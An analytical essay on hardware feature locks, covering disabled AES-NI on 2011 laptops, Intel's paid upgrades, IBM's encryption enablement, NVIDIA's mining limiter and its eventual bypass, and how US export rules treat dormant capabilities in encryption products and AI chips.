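A hypervisor, which runs virtual machines, can hide the flag. Xen, a widely used hypervisor, lists the flags that a virtual machine may see, and the list did not include AES-NI until May 2010, when Deegan (2010), *hvm*, added it. Before then, someone checking from inside such a virtual machine would have seen no AES-NI even on a processor where it worked. The operating system can also interfere with the check. Kogler and colleagues found that Intel chips since the generation after Sandy Bridge let the operating system intercept the CPUID instruction,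 and their test software used this to return stored answers.

Software can also give a false positive. BoringSSL, Google's encryption library, has a test setting that makes it use invented flags in place of the processor's own. *Gate VAES codepaths on is_hwaes to fix a theoretical concern* notes that someone could use this setting to create a combination of flags that no real processor has. A program that relied on the library would then get a wrong result, but a separate tool that read the processor's own flags would be unaffected.

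The AES-NI flag can also be missing for different reasons. Hutchings, in *crypto*, corrected a Linux driver that had inferred AES-NI support from other features. That inference fails on the Core i3-2310M, which does not offer the instructions. The flag is missing on that chip because of how Intel sold it, but on an i7-2630QM it could be missing because of the register or old microcode.

*Intel i5-2500 CPU Features Missing in Action* describes a new i7-3770 on which Intel's tool first reported AES and virtualization as present. After the owner reloaded the BIOS, reinstalled Windows Server and added server roles, the tool reported both as absent. The owner suspected the operating system. That could be right if one of the roles was virtualization, since the tool would then be reading the processor's features through a hypervisor, but the reloaded BIOS is an equally likely cause.

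Running an AES-NI instruction can show whether the feature works even when its flag is hidden, because hiding the flag does not in itself disable the circuits. Belousov suggested that the Supermicro owner use AES-NI and see what breaks. If AES-NI is off, the processor raises an illegal-instruction error, which a well-written test program can catch and report. Intel's demonstration program shut down when Skywise forced it to use AES, as one would expect from a program that doesn't catch the error. The shutdown is weaker evidence than an error report, since programs crash for many reasons.

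A successful run on one core does not show that AES-NI is enabled on the others, because each core has its own register and faulty firmware could configure them differently. A careful test therefore runs the instruction on every core. The instruction could also appear to work while disabled if the operating system catches the error and calculates the answer in software. This would be unusual on a laptop, and timing the instruction would reveal it.

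Privileged software can also read the register directly. Hung (2019) added the register, 0x13C, to a tool that checks the registers of Intel Atom chips. A value of 11 means that the register is a reason why AES-NI is off. A value of 01 does not guarantee that AES-NI is available, because an i7-2630QM with old microcode could have that setting and still lack the instructions.

### Timing encryption

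The best way to check the other results is to measure encryption speed, provided the tester knows what speed to expect. Andy Polyakov, who wrote much of OpenSSL's fast encryption code, measured AES-NI on several generations of Intel processors. The figures below are in processor cycles per byte with a 128-bit key, so lower is faster.

| Processor generation | CBC encryption (each block needs the one before) | CTR (blocks are independent) | XTS (common for disks) |
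|---|---|---|---|
| Westmere, 2010 | 3.77 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Sandy Bridge, 2011 | 5.07 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The spread arises because the processor can work on several blocks at once in some modes but not in others. With a 128-bit key, AES puts each 16-byte block through 10 rounds, and on Sandy Bridge the instruction for a round takes 8 cycles. In CBC encryption each round must wait for the previous one, so encryption takes at least 10 × 8 ÷ 16 = 5 cycles per byte. With independent blocks, the processor can start a new AES instruction every cycle and have up to eight in progress at once, which lowers the minimum to 5 ÷ 8, or about 0.63 cycles per byte. Polyakov's measurements come close to both limits.

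A tester who times AES to check whether AES-NI is enabled could easily get the wrong answer by overlooking the effects of encryption mode and software library. With AES-NI working normally on Sandy Bridge, CBC encryption takes almost seven times as long per byte as CTR. SUPERCOP's *Implementation notes* (2024), from a project that benchmarks encryption software, covers a Sandy Bridge machine with the same identifying signature as the 2011 laptops. On the same AES test, the best result was 13,386 cycles with the OpenSSL library and 19,127 with Crypto++, a 43% difference. Background programs and changes in clock speed add further noise. A sound test compares the result with that of the same program, in the same mode, on a similar machine where AES-NI definitely works.

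Gueron's figure for OpenSSL without AES-NI, on a processor of the previous generation, was 19.60 cycles per byte. At the i7-2630QM's base speed of 2.0 GHz, that would be about 100 megabytes a second on one core. Polyakov's XTS figure with AES-NI gives about 2.2 gigabytes a second. The ratio of about 20 is only a rough comparison, not a measurement of the speedup from the firmware update, because the processors and modes differ, but a difference anywhere near that size would be easy to notice.

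Timing tests are much more reliable for showing that AES-NI is on than for showing that it is off. Very fast encryption is hard to fake on a given chip, but anyone can slow encryption down by choosing a poor library or running something else at the same time. This hardly matters to an owner who hopes to find the feature working, but it does matter to someone checking that a feature is off on another person's machine, because that person may have slowed the encryption deliberately. This is one reason proposals for AI chips use attestation.

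### Slower encryption, but still encryption

Software AES produces the same encrypted data as AES-NI, so a laptop without the instructions can read a disk encrypted on a laptop that has them. Files remain accessible when the firmware turns the instructions off.

javex's laptop is a good example. Linux refused to load its AES-NI driver because the processor did not report the feature, but the main disk was encrypted and worked normally, with a general-purpose AES driver doing the job. What javex complained about was speed. The laptop had a new solid-state drive, and the processor could not encrypt data as fast as the drive could handle it. Someone with a slow hard disk might never have noticed.

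The owners also went without AES-NI's protection against timing attacks. FreeBSD's *AESNI(4)* (2010), the manual for Belousov's driver, gives this protection as AES-NI's advantage besides speed. It matters more on a shared server, where strangers run programs on the same machine, than on a gaming laptop.

The switch slowed encryption but would not have prevented it. The slowdown depended on how much data people were encrypting and how fast the rest of the machine was.

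## What happened to other processor features sold locked

Intel and ASUS never explained why AES-NI was off on the 2011 laptops. In other cases, the companies said they had locked features deliberately. Intel twice sold processors with extra features that customers could pay to turn on. IBM's mainframes need a separately ordered feature before their built-in encryption works. NVIDIA slowed cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards while leaving games at full speed.

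How long each lock lasted probably depended more on how much users stood to gain by breaking it than on its engineering. The owner of a cheap desktop could buy Intel's upgrade or do without it, and a mainframe customer could get encryption at no charge. A miner with hundreds of cards, however, lost income for as long as NVIDIA's limit worked.

### A $50 code for a cheap desktop processor

In September 2010, Intel started its Upgrade Service with one desktop processor, the 2.8 GHz Pentium G6951. Owners could pay $50 for an activation code and enter it into a Windows 7 program. The code unlocked a megabyte of cache, which is fast memory on the chip, and hyper-threading, which lets one core work on two streams of instructions at once. Intel called the upgraded chip the Pentium G6952.

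Only Intel could supply the codes. The upgrade also needed particular motherboard hardware, which suggests that firmware on the board helped to apply it.

The price of the upgrade code was hard to defend. One reviewer noticed that a Core i3-530, which already had the extra cache and hyper-threading and ran slightly faster, cost only $15 more than the G6951. The code therefore made sense only for someone who already owned the G6951 and did not want to replace it. Intel argued that the upgrade saved people from taking their computers apart.

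TechRadar later called the reaction from the trade press and enthusiasts "swift and hostile". In 2011 Intel extended the scheme to four Sandy Bridge processors and offered it in nine countries, although TechRadar describes it as limited to a single model. On these chips the code mainly raised clock speed, by 16% to 23% depending on the model. A laptop with a Core i3-2312M went from 2.1 to 2.5 GHz and gained a megabyte of cache. Intel ended the service later that year.

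In the summer of 2011, Intel was selling upgrades for some Sandy Bridge chips while telling owners of others to ask their laptop maker for AES-NI. None of the laptop owners who got AES-NI working mentioned a fee. Intel evidently could charge for dormant features on this generation but did not do so for encryption. It could also deliver the paid upgrade to owners through a Windows program, without involving the laptop maker.

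The Upgrade Service provides almost no evidence about how strong such a lock can be, because few people had a reason to attack it. It lasted about a year, on cheap processors, and a better chip cost little more.

### Licences for server processors

Intel tried again with server processors, unveiling Software Defined Silicon in 2021 and later renaming it Intel On Demand, according to TechSpot. The service covered fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors, and Intel listed a security upgrade, a feature for managing groups of disks and three accelerators (blocks of circuits that each take over one kind of job from the general-purpose cores). One accelerator, QuickAssist, speeds up encryption and compression, so Intel was again holding back faster encryption, but this time customers had an official way to buy it.

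Customers could pay once for a licence, either when the server was built or afterwards, or they could pay for what they used. Supermicro sold one-time licences, HPE charged by use, and Lenovo offered both. Server makers were therefore intermediaries between Intel and the customer, as laptop makers had been in 2011, but unlike the laptop makers they could sell access to the locked features.

The lock was much stricter than the AES-NI register, which checks for no licence. The Linux kernel's documentation for the On Demand driver describes the unlocking procedure:

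1. The owner writes a key certificate into a small permanent memory that the processor reserves for On Demand.
2. The owner writes an activation payload for the feature into the same memory.
3. The hardware uses the certificate to check that the payload is authentic and, if it is, changes the processor's configuration.
4. The owner does a cold reboot, which means cutting the power and starting again, and the feature is then fully on.

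The processor can also produce a state certificate, which describes its current licences, and a meter certificate, which shows how much the owner has used the features. Intel added the meter certificate in late 2022.

These are many of the parts that a scheme of signed licences for AI chips would need, and Intel put them into ordinary server processors. The main difference is that Intel locked only extra features. A Xeon with no On Demand licence was still a good server processor, and a customer who disliked the terms could do without the extras.

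Intel appears to have quietly ended On Demand. It archived the project's public code in November 2025, which leaves the code readable but closed to changes, and removed most of the project's documents from the web, according to a report by the Linux news site Phoronix relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. The feature is also missing from Intel's newer Xeon 6 and 600-series processors, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. Tom's Hardware inferred the cancellation from these signs and did not cite an announcement by Intel.

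The Linux kernel's list of maintainers still marks the On Demand driver as "Supported", with an Intel engineer responsible for it. "Supported" means that looking after the code is part of somebody's job, and the code here includes the driver, a tool for using it and a set of tests. The listing doesn't show that Intel still sells licences, because customers who already bought them need a working driver either way. As of 2026, Intel has probably stopped developing On Demand but still maintains the software that existing servers use.

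Trade-press reports attribute the service's end to poor demand. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Data Streaming Accelerator* says that the service was never widely adopted, that Intel maintained it only sporadically, and that the largest cloud companies saw little sense in paying extra for silicon already in their racks. Tom's Hardware describes the same complaint among server buyers, who felt that Intel wanted them to pay twice. The reports give no sales figures, but none of them attributes the service's end to a bypass, so the lock may well have still been secure when Intel lost interest in it.

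Buyers tolerate some charges for locked features. A reader of Tom's Hardware pointed out that NVIDIA runs licence servers for sharing its workstation graphics cards among virtual machines. This is closer to a software charge, and in TechRadar's view customers treat software charges separately from the hardware they have bought.

After the service is cancelled, owners who bought a permanent activation should keep the feature, because the licence is stored on the chip. Anyone who never bought one has working circuits that only Intel can unlock, and Intel may no longer be willing to do so. The problem would be worse for an AI chip that needed a new licence every few months, because it would stop working altogether if the issuer closed down.

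### Encryption as a separate order at IBM

IBM's mainframes have a close equivalent of AES-NI, a set of encryption instructions called CPACF. According to IBM's *CP Assist for Cryptographic Functions (CPACF)*, the instructions need no extra hardware, but they do need microcode that the customer orders as feature 3863 at no charge. Without it, the machine cannot use CPACF for AES or the older DES ciphers. Hash functions, which reduce data to a short, irreversible fingerprint, still work.

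The i7-2630QM also needed microcode from its manufacturer, but a mainframe customer, unlike the chip's owner, can order the feature by number at no charge.

Sipples, a senior architect at IBM, wrote on a mailing list for mainframe users that IBM's representative or business partner normally adds feature 3863 to the order "reflexively". The feature is available almost everywhere, but Sipples had heard of one or a few places with "peculiar import regulations", where a customer might need a permit first.

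IBM's product documentation gives no reason for the extra step, but IBM (2026) says in a post on its community site that customers must activate the feature "to comply with export regulation". Sipples wrote of import rules rather than export rules, though a machine crossing a border may have to satisfy both. The link to export law rests on a single blog post, but the post is on IBM's own site and fits the way the lock works, since encryption is off by default and hashing is not.

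IBM ties encryption instructions to trade rules, which makes the ASUS support agent's remark about "a U.S. regulation" a little less strange. But IBM supplies the microcode that enables them to nearly everyone who orders a machine, so its practice is no reason for ASUS to leave AES-NI off.

IBM's *Cryptography* (2004), a draft chapter on the z990 mainframe, already marks some functions as requiring "CPACF enablement", and the requirement was still there in 2026. According to IBM's *CP Assist for Cryptographic Functions (CPACF) DES/TDES Enablement* (2014), customers also need the enablement feature (3863) to install separate encryption cards. A customer who was refused the feature could not use a card instead, and would have to encrypt in ordinary software, as the laptop owners did.

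This lock has lasted twenty-two years, far longer than any of the others, but that doesn't show it is hard to break. Nearly every customer who wants encryption gets it free with the machine, and IBM or a partner is usually involved in the order. Because of the lock, somebody has to check the destination before the encryption is turned on. That would be useful for a licensing rule if few people failed the check and those who did had no strong reason to get around it.

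### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA's customers did have a reason to fight a lock. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were competing with gamers for graphics cards. Mining means repeating one calculation, called a hash, as many times as possible, which graphics chips do well. On 18 February, Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the GeForce RTX 3060, due a week later, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half.

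Owners could not buy a code to lift the limit. NVIDIA instead offered miners a separate line of products, the CMP cards, which could not produce graphics and had no socket for a monitor. Wuebbling presented the limit and the separate cards as a way to get cards to gamers. They also let NVIDIA sell different products to two groups that had been buying the same one, a form of segmentation much like Intel's.

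This is the closest commercial case to AI chips, because the limiter worked on a graphics processor and slowed one workload without slowing others. By contrast, NVIDIA's A800 and H800, reduced versions of its AI chips for the Chinese market, are slower for any work that depends on the reduced part.

NVIDIA was confident about the design. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quotes the company describing "the secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS" (the graphics card's own firmware). The lock therefore depended on three of the places where a chip maker can put a switch, and a miner would supposedly have had to defeat all three together.

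Within about three months of the launch, NVIDIA accidentally became the first to defeat the limit when it published a driver for software developers that lacked the complete throttling code. Two German technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that the RTX 3060 could mine at full speed with this driver, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. NVIDIA confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and removed the limit "in some configurations".

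NVIDIA removed the driver from its website but could not take back the copies people had already downloaded. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* contrasted NVIDIA's admission with earlier claims that several levels of security would make the limiter unhackable.

AnandTech concluded that software security is only as strong as its weakest link. The statement also shows that the weak link came from within NVIDIA. Its engineers needed a driver without the limit, so an official unlocked version existed from the start, and the limit would hold only if that version never got out. Any maker of a gated AI chip would probably have a similar unlocked version for testing.

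In May 2021, NVIDIA extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and labelled them "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR), according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*. Buyers could therefore see what they were getting, unlike the owner of a 2011 ASUS laptop. NVIDIA did not limit existing cards. When it launched the first limiter, it had told PC Gamer, for *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*, that it was not slowing anything customers already owned. The episode therefore did not test the harder task of restricting a chip after its owner has paid for full speed.

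The updated limiter lasted longer but was bypassed in stages. By August 2021, mining software could reach 70% of a card's full mining speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. If the limiter had held a card to 50%, this was 40% more mining from the same hardware. On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced a complete unlock, which The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reported the next day. The unlock covered the LHR cards except the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB version of the RTX 3080, and TechPowerUp said another site had confirmed it independently.

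Cibean, in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*, presents the NiceHash release as a real bypass, after a false alarm a couple of months earlier over a tool that had claimed to restore full speed. By 19 May, all three versions of the limiter had been at least partly bypassed, as Harmer (2022) reported in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*.

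Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* says that everyone had expected someone to crack the limiter eventually. Still, it took a year before most LHR cards could mine at full speed, and miners were still losing about 30% during the last nine months. The Block noted that card prices had been falling since the start of 2022, and Cibean expected Ethereum to abandon mining soon, which it did that September. A lock needed only during a shortage can serve its purpose even if it is eventually broken. It is unclear whether this one helped gamers much, because cryptocurrency prices and chip supply were changing at the same time.

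### How far these cases test a security lock

Nearly all the evidence on how long these locks last comes from NVIDIA's mining limiter, because it is the only one that many owners badly wanted to break. They regained most of their cards' full mining speed within months and almost all of it in little over a year, using software that anyone with the right card could download. As with the modified BIOS files for the ASUS laptops, an unlock that exists as a file can be used on many chips almost as easily as on one.

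The limiter may have been unusually hard to build, though, because it had to recognise mining among everything else a graphics card does. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, expects that switching off a whole AI chip would take simpler changes, because the firmware would not have to tell one workload from another. A limit aimed only at AI training would be harder to make work than NVIDIA's was. Every Ethereum miner had to perform the same published calculation, while developers can write a training program in many ways and rewrite it when a chip starts slowing it down.

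The commercial cases also give some idea of what it costs to maintain a lock, although none of the companies published a figure. Intel had to maintain a driver, tools and a network of sellers for On Demand. NVIDIA went through three versions of the limiter in about fifteen months and created a separate range of cards. Even for a free feature, IBM needs someone who knows which countries require a permit. A company pays for this work while the lock earns money or satisfies a regulator, and On Demand suggests how quickly it can lose interest afterwards.

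Customers' reactions depended heavily on price. People resented paying Intel for circuits they already had, but there is no sign of similar anger about IBM's lock, which customers can open for free. However, the evidence about IBM comes from the company and one of its employees, who are less likely than customers to report complaints. NVIDIA's limit was popular with some of the gamers it was meant to help but unpopular with miners, so treating buyers as a single group can hide the fact that a lock favours some of them over others.

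None of this shows how well a lock would resist a government. Miners wanted cheap software that ran at home, whereas a state could pay for laboratory equipment. Petrie's list of threats also includes stealing the manufacturer's signing key and getting an employee to plant a weakness in the firmware. Petrie worries most about cheap attacks that spread, because physical attacks might be slow to repeat on thousands of chips. But a state that needed only a few hundred working chips might accept the expense.

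The commercial record is equally weak evidence that a lock built for security would fail. Intel only needed paying to be easier than cheating for most customers, and NVIDIA only needed its gaming cards to be a worse investment for miners. In Petrie's design, the chip would refuse unsigned or outdated firmware, and outside researchers would attack the system before anyone depended on it. Those protections address some, but not all, of what went wrong at NVIDIA. Petrie warns that one faulty official release could remain usable indefinitely on any chip whose owner never installs a later one. A miner who had saved the driver NVIDIA released by accident would have had good reason not to update.

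The table sets the four deliberate locks beside AES-NI.

| Lock | What it withheld | Where it sat | Who could open it officially | How long it held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-NI on 2011 laptops | Fast encryption instructions | A register set by firmware; on some models, microcode too | The laptop maker, with microcode from Intel where needed | Months on some models, years on others | Some makers released a new BIOS; some owners modified their own |
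| Intel Upgrade Service, 2010 | Cache and hyper-threading; later, clock speed | Probably firmware on supported motherboards | Intel, for $50 on the first model | About a year, with little reason for anyone to attack it | Intel withdrew it in 2011 after hostile reviews |
| Intel On Demand, unveiled 2021 | Accelerators, a security upgrade and disk features | Licence memory and checking hardware in the processor | Intel, through server makers, for a fee | Until Intel lost interest; press reports of its end blame demand | Intel archived the code in November 2025 and left the feature out of newer Xeons |
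| IBM feature 3863 | AES and DES instructions, but not hashing | Microcode | IBM, free of charge, subject to local rules | From 2004 or earlier, with little reason for anyone to attack it | Still in use in 2026 |
| NVIDIA mining limiter, 2021 | About half of Ethereum mining speed | Driver, card firmware and silicon together | Nobody outside NVIDIA | About three months at most before NVIDIA's accident; a year on most later cards | Miners restored full speed on most cards in May 2022 |

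## How export law treats a capability that is present but switched off

IBM ships its mainframes with AES switched off, partly because of export rules, and an ASUS support agent blamed "a U.S. regulation" for the missing AES-NI on the company's laptops. Switching off a feature helps a company with export law only if officials treat the feature as absent. The American encryption rule does not cover encryption that can be turned on only with an individual licence key or something similar, but the 2022 American rule on AI chips counted a chip's links as fast if anyone could program them to be fast.

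Both rules are entries in the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology that the US Department of Commerce maintains through its Bureau of Industry and Security. Entry 5A002 covers encryption products, and entry 3A090 covers powerful AI chips. Selling a listed product abroad may require a licence, depending on the destination and the buyer. Manufacturers mostly classify their own products, so a lock that takes a product out of an entry can let them export it without applying for a licence.

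### Encryption that only a key can turn on

Entry 5A002 covers products that protect data with keys longer than 56 bits, according to an outline by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The shortest AES key is 128 bits, so a product with working AES matches the entry unless an exclusion applies.

The exclusion for dormant encryption comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive civilian goods and write them into their own laws. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2010) records a new term, "cryptographic activation", and a new note using that term in the encryption entry. The United States adopted both on 20 May 2011, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2010 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2011).

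In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* still defined cryptographic activation as enabling encryption through a mechanism that the manufacturer built and that is uniquely bound to a single item, or to one customer who may own several. The bureau's examples are licence keys based on serial numbers and digitally signed certificates. Under the 2011 note, a product stayed outside the entry if nobody could use its encryption, or if cryptographic activation was the only way to make it usable. Once someone activated the encryption, the product came under the entry.

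In the same rule, the bureau added the activating mechanism to the list, with matching entries for software and technology. A company could therefore export a network router with dormant encryption as if it had none, but the means of activating the encryption was itself controlled. This moves the check from the router to the activation key, which is reasonable if the manufacturer issues each key to a known customer.

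The Bureau of Industry and Security described all this as a clarification of existing policy rather than a new control on dormant encryption. Consistent with that, IBM was already shipping mainframes with dormant encryption in 2004, six years before the Wassenaar governments defined the term, although it is unclear which provision IBM relied on.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) reworded 5A002 to make the exclusion part of the main test. The entry then covered encryption that was usable without cryptographic activation or that someone had already activated. The Bureau explains in its guidance that this did not change which products were excluded from control.

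Under the present wording, the security of the lock also matters. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation*, 5A002 covers encryption that someone can activate through an insecure mechanism. If a manufacturer ties each key to one machine but the keys are easy to forge, the product counts as if its encryption were on.

The bureau's explanation does not define "secure" or describe a test for it, and nobody has to attack the lock before the product ships. A manufacturer that classifies a product as dormant thinks the lock fits the wording, but the classification is weak evidence that the lock would resist an owner who tried to break it. Of the commercial locks, Intel's On Demand looks most like the bureau's examples, if Intel issued each activation for a single processor.

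### Could a regulation have kept AES-NI off?

In June 2011, a few weeks after the dormant-encryption note took effect, an ASUS laptop with an i7-2630QM still needed BIOS and microcode updates to turn on AES-NI. Neither file was bound to one laptop or one customer, so the update was not cryptographic activation, and the laptop did not qualify for the exclusion.

The laptop would have matched 5A002 even with AES-NI disabled, because Windows, which these laptops normally came with, can encrypt with AES in software. The entry depends on key length, not encryption speed, so disabling the instructions did not take the laptops out of it, even if that was ASUS's aim.

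Matching the entry also carried little risk for ASUS, because the rules are much lighter for mass-market products, roughly those anyone can buy from a shop's ordinary stock. Until June 2010, a company with a new mass-market encryption product had to wait 30 days for a technical review before exporting it. For most such products, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) replaced the wait with an online registration and a yearly report. The registration covered the company rather than each product, and the company had to repeat it only if its answers changed. Other exporters could rely on the manufacturer's registration instead of filing their own.

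A few categories still required the 30-day review. If Intel's processors fell into one of them when sold as components, Intel was responsible for the paperwork. Intel was already selling the i7-2720QM with AES-NI enabled.

The same 2010 rule excluded many products that use encryption only to support some other function. Laptops did not qualify, because under the old text, reprinted on the Export Law Blog, the exclusion does not cover anything whose primary function is to be a computer. Laptops therefore depended on the mass-market provisions, which applied in much the same way whether AES-NI was on or off.

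A better argument for the support agent's explanation is that the new control on activating software took effect on 20 May 2011, eleven days before Skywise started the forum thread about the G73SW. The control covered software designed or modified to bring a product up to a controlled level of encryption. A cautious lawyer at ASUS could have decided that a BIOS file enabling AES-NI was software of this kind, and that posting it on a public support site would export it to the whole world. ASUS e-mailed a BIOS to Clarkis117 but never put it on the site, which is consistent with that worry.

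But the rule's text doesn't support this argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it was addressing upgrades to products that would not otherwise perform controlled encryption, and these laptops already performed it. The new control also can't be why the firmware originally had AES-NI off, because ASUS had sold these machines before the rule took effect. And ASUS did release a BIOS with AES-NI for the N53SN.

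American rules may not even have applied. ASUS is Taiwanese, and US export law covers foreign-made goods only in some circumstances, such as when they contain enough controlled American content. Another country's import rules could have given ASUS a reason to be careful, since Sipples of IBM had heard that a few places require a permit for encryption. But those would not be US regulations, and software AES would presumably have raised the same problem.

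So the agent's explanation is very probably wrong about the law. Someone at ASUS may still have believed it, and that mistake could have delayed the update just as a real rule would. The explanation is even less plausible under later guidance. A later chart by the Bureau of Industry and Security lists an exclusion that fits AES-NI almost exactly, covering general-purpose computers whose encryption follows published standards and is integral to a mass-market processor.

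### A chip "programmable to have" fast links

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) treated AI chips much more strictly. In its October 2022 rule, it sought to limit China's access to chips that could help its armed forces through AI and through supercomputers for weapons design. Exporting a chip that matched the new entry, 3A090, to China required a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse.

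A chip had to meet two thresholds to match the entry. First, it had to have, or be "programmable to have", a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second or more to and from other chips, not counting ordinary working memory.

The second threshold was a processing score of 4,800. The score is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The i7-2630QM scores about 4 by this formula.

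The words "programmable to have" prevented sellers from avoiding the rule by shipping the full chip with firmware that slowed its links but that the buyer could undo. The rule also made no exception for a limit that only the manufacturer could lift. If signed firmware could restore the links to 600 gigabytes a second, on a plain reading the chip was programmable to have that rate, however carefully the manufacturer guarded its signing key. If a blown fuse had permanently slowed the links, the chip would have stayed below the threshold.

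The phrase applied only to the links. For arithmetic, a technical note required exporters to use the highest speed theoretically possible with every processing element running at once. Firmware that slowed the arithmetic would not have lowered the score, because the elements were still there and could still run.

Two details make the plain reading a little less certain. The entry also covered field-programmable chips, whose circuits the customer configures after purchase, and the bureau may have had these partly in mind when it wrote "programmable". The technical note let exporters assume that the transfer rate was the highest one the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. A manufacturer that advertised only the reduced rate could have tried to rely on this, but that would have been risky if it knew how to restore the full rate.

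The bureau did not explain why it treated AI chips differently from encryption, but there are good reasons to. Any computer can run AES in software, so a leaked activation key gives a foreign buyer little they didn't already have. With AI chips, the hardware itself is scarce. Once thousands of capped chips are in China, a single leaked unlock could release all the capability the rule was meant to withhold, and border controls could no longer prevent it.

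### How NVIDIA slowed its links

NVIDIA's main AI chip at the time, the A100, had a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. In November 2022 the company introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the rate cut to 400. NVIDIA told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test and could not be programmed to exceed it. This closely follows the wording of the rule, so the company evidently understood that a reversible limit would not comply. NVIDIA did not explain in the statement how it made the limit permanent, though a fuse is the most likely method.

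The A800's arithmetic was as fast as the A100's. At 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, it scored 4,992, just over the second threshold. But the entry covered only chips that met both thresholds, so the A800's slower links were enough to exclude it. NVIDIA then did the same with its next generation, selling the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, in China.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the transfer-rate test, explaining that it had learned of chips below the 2022 thresholds that were nearly as good for training AI models. In the same document, the bureau told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer rate as a criterion, but its description of the revised entry contains no such test.

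The revised entry uses total processing performance, which is a tidied-up version of the old score, and performance density, which is roughly that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The second measure is there to stop buyers from getting the same power by ordering a larger number of smaller chips. These were the thresholds in October 2023:

| Part of the entry | Total processing performance | Performance density |
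|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, the most powerful chips | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, less powerful chips | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

The A800, which scored 4,992, and the H800, which scored more than three times as high, now fell under the entry on arithmetic performance alone. The entry did not cover chips that scored below 4,800 and were neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Exporters of chips in 3A090.b could use an exception that required them to notify the bureau before a sale to China and wait up to 25 days for an answer.

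The bureau has since amended the entry. By August 2026, the definitions in *Part 772* referred to a note in 3A090.a about estimating a chip's transistor count, so the current test may involve more than the 2023 figures.

A manufacturer could still get under the 2023 thresholds by switching off part of a chip, but it had to switch off processing units rather than links to other chips. Suppose it fuses off enough processing units on an 800-square-millimetre chip to bring the score down to 2,000. The chip's density is then 2.5, and it falls outside every row of the table. A firmware cap would probably not have the same effect, because the new score, like the old one, measures theoretical peak speed.

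The A800 episode is poor evidence about whether locks can be undone. The bureau said it changed the rule because of how useful such chips were as sold, and it did not mention anyone restoring the faster links. NVIDIA's limit may have worked perfectly. The bureau had restricted the wrong thing, or at least had not restricted the right thing enough. A manufacturer that spends money on a lock therefore runs the risk that officials will later stop counting it.

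### Where the two rules disagree

A 2011 laptop processor is far too slow to fall under 3A090, the AI chip rule, and the encryption rule does not cover an AI chip's links because they are not encryption. But each rule contains a principle about features that are switched off, and the table applies both principles to the same set of locks, using the current encryption rule and the 2022 wording of the AI chip rule.

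| Product and lock | By the encryption rule | By "programmable to have" |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 laptop; one BIOS file turns on AES-NI on every machine of that model | Feature counts as on | Feature counts as on |
| AI chip; one firmware file lifts the cap on every chip | Counts as uncapped | Counts as uncapped |
| AI chip; the cap lifts only with a signed licence for that one chip | Counts as capped, if the mechanism is secure | Counts as uncapped |
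| AI chip; a fuse makes the cap permanent | Counts as capped | Counts as capped |

The rules differ only in the third row, which covers a lock that opens for one chip at a time. Most schemes for licensing AI chips need this kind of lock. Both rules give credit for a permanent lock, and neither gives credit for one that a single file can open everywhere, which is the kind the laptops had.

Under the encryption approach, a manufacturer could export the capped chip as a lesser product and ask permission only when it issued the licence that lifted the cap. Until then, the buyer would have the chip and governments would have to rely on the lock. Under the 2022 approach, the manufacturer would need permission to export the chip at all, so the lock would bring no legal benefit on its own. Officials could still make a lock a condition of that permission, as an extra safeguard on a sale they had already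 examined.

### The request for technical solutions

In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also invited comments on technical solutions that would keep a chip from being used with large numbers of others to train the most capable AI models. The bureau could then exempt chips with such a solution from entry 3A090, and computers containing them from the matching entry, 4A090.

The bureau gave the example of a manufacturer selling a sealed group of up to 256 AI chips, along with the ordinary processors and network cards they need. The chips would communicate at full speed within the group, but traffic between the group and anything outside it would be limited to 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction. For comparison, the 2022 threshold was 600 gigabytes a second for a single chip. A customer could train small or medium-sized models on one group, but training a very large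 model across many groups would be extremely slow.

The devices in the group would have to recognise one another, because otherwise the owner could add more devices. In the bureau's example, each device would give the others a cryptographic signature, made with a private key stored in a tamperproof part of its silicon. A chip from another group would lack an accepted signature, and the devices could block full-speed data exchange with it.

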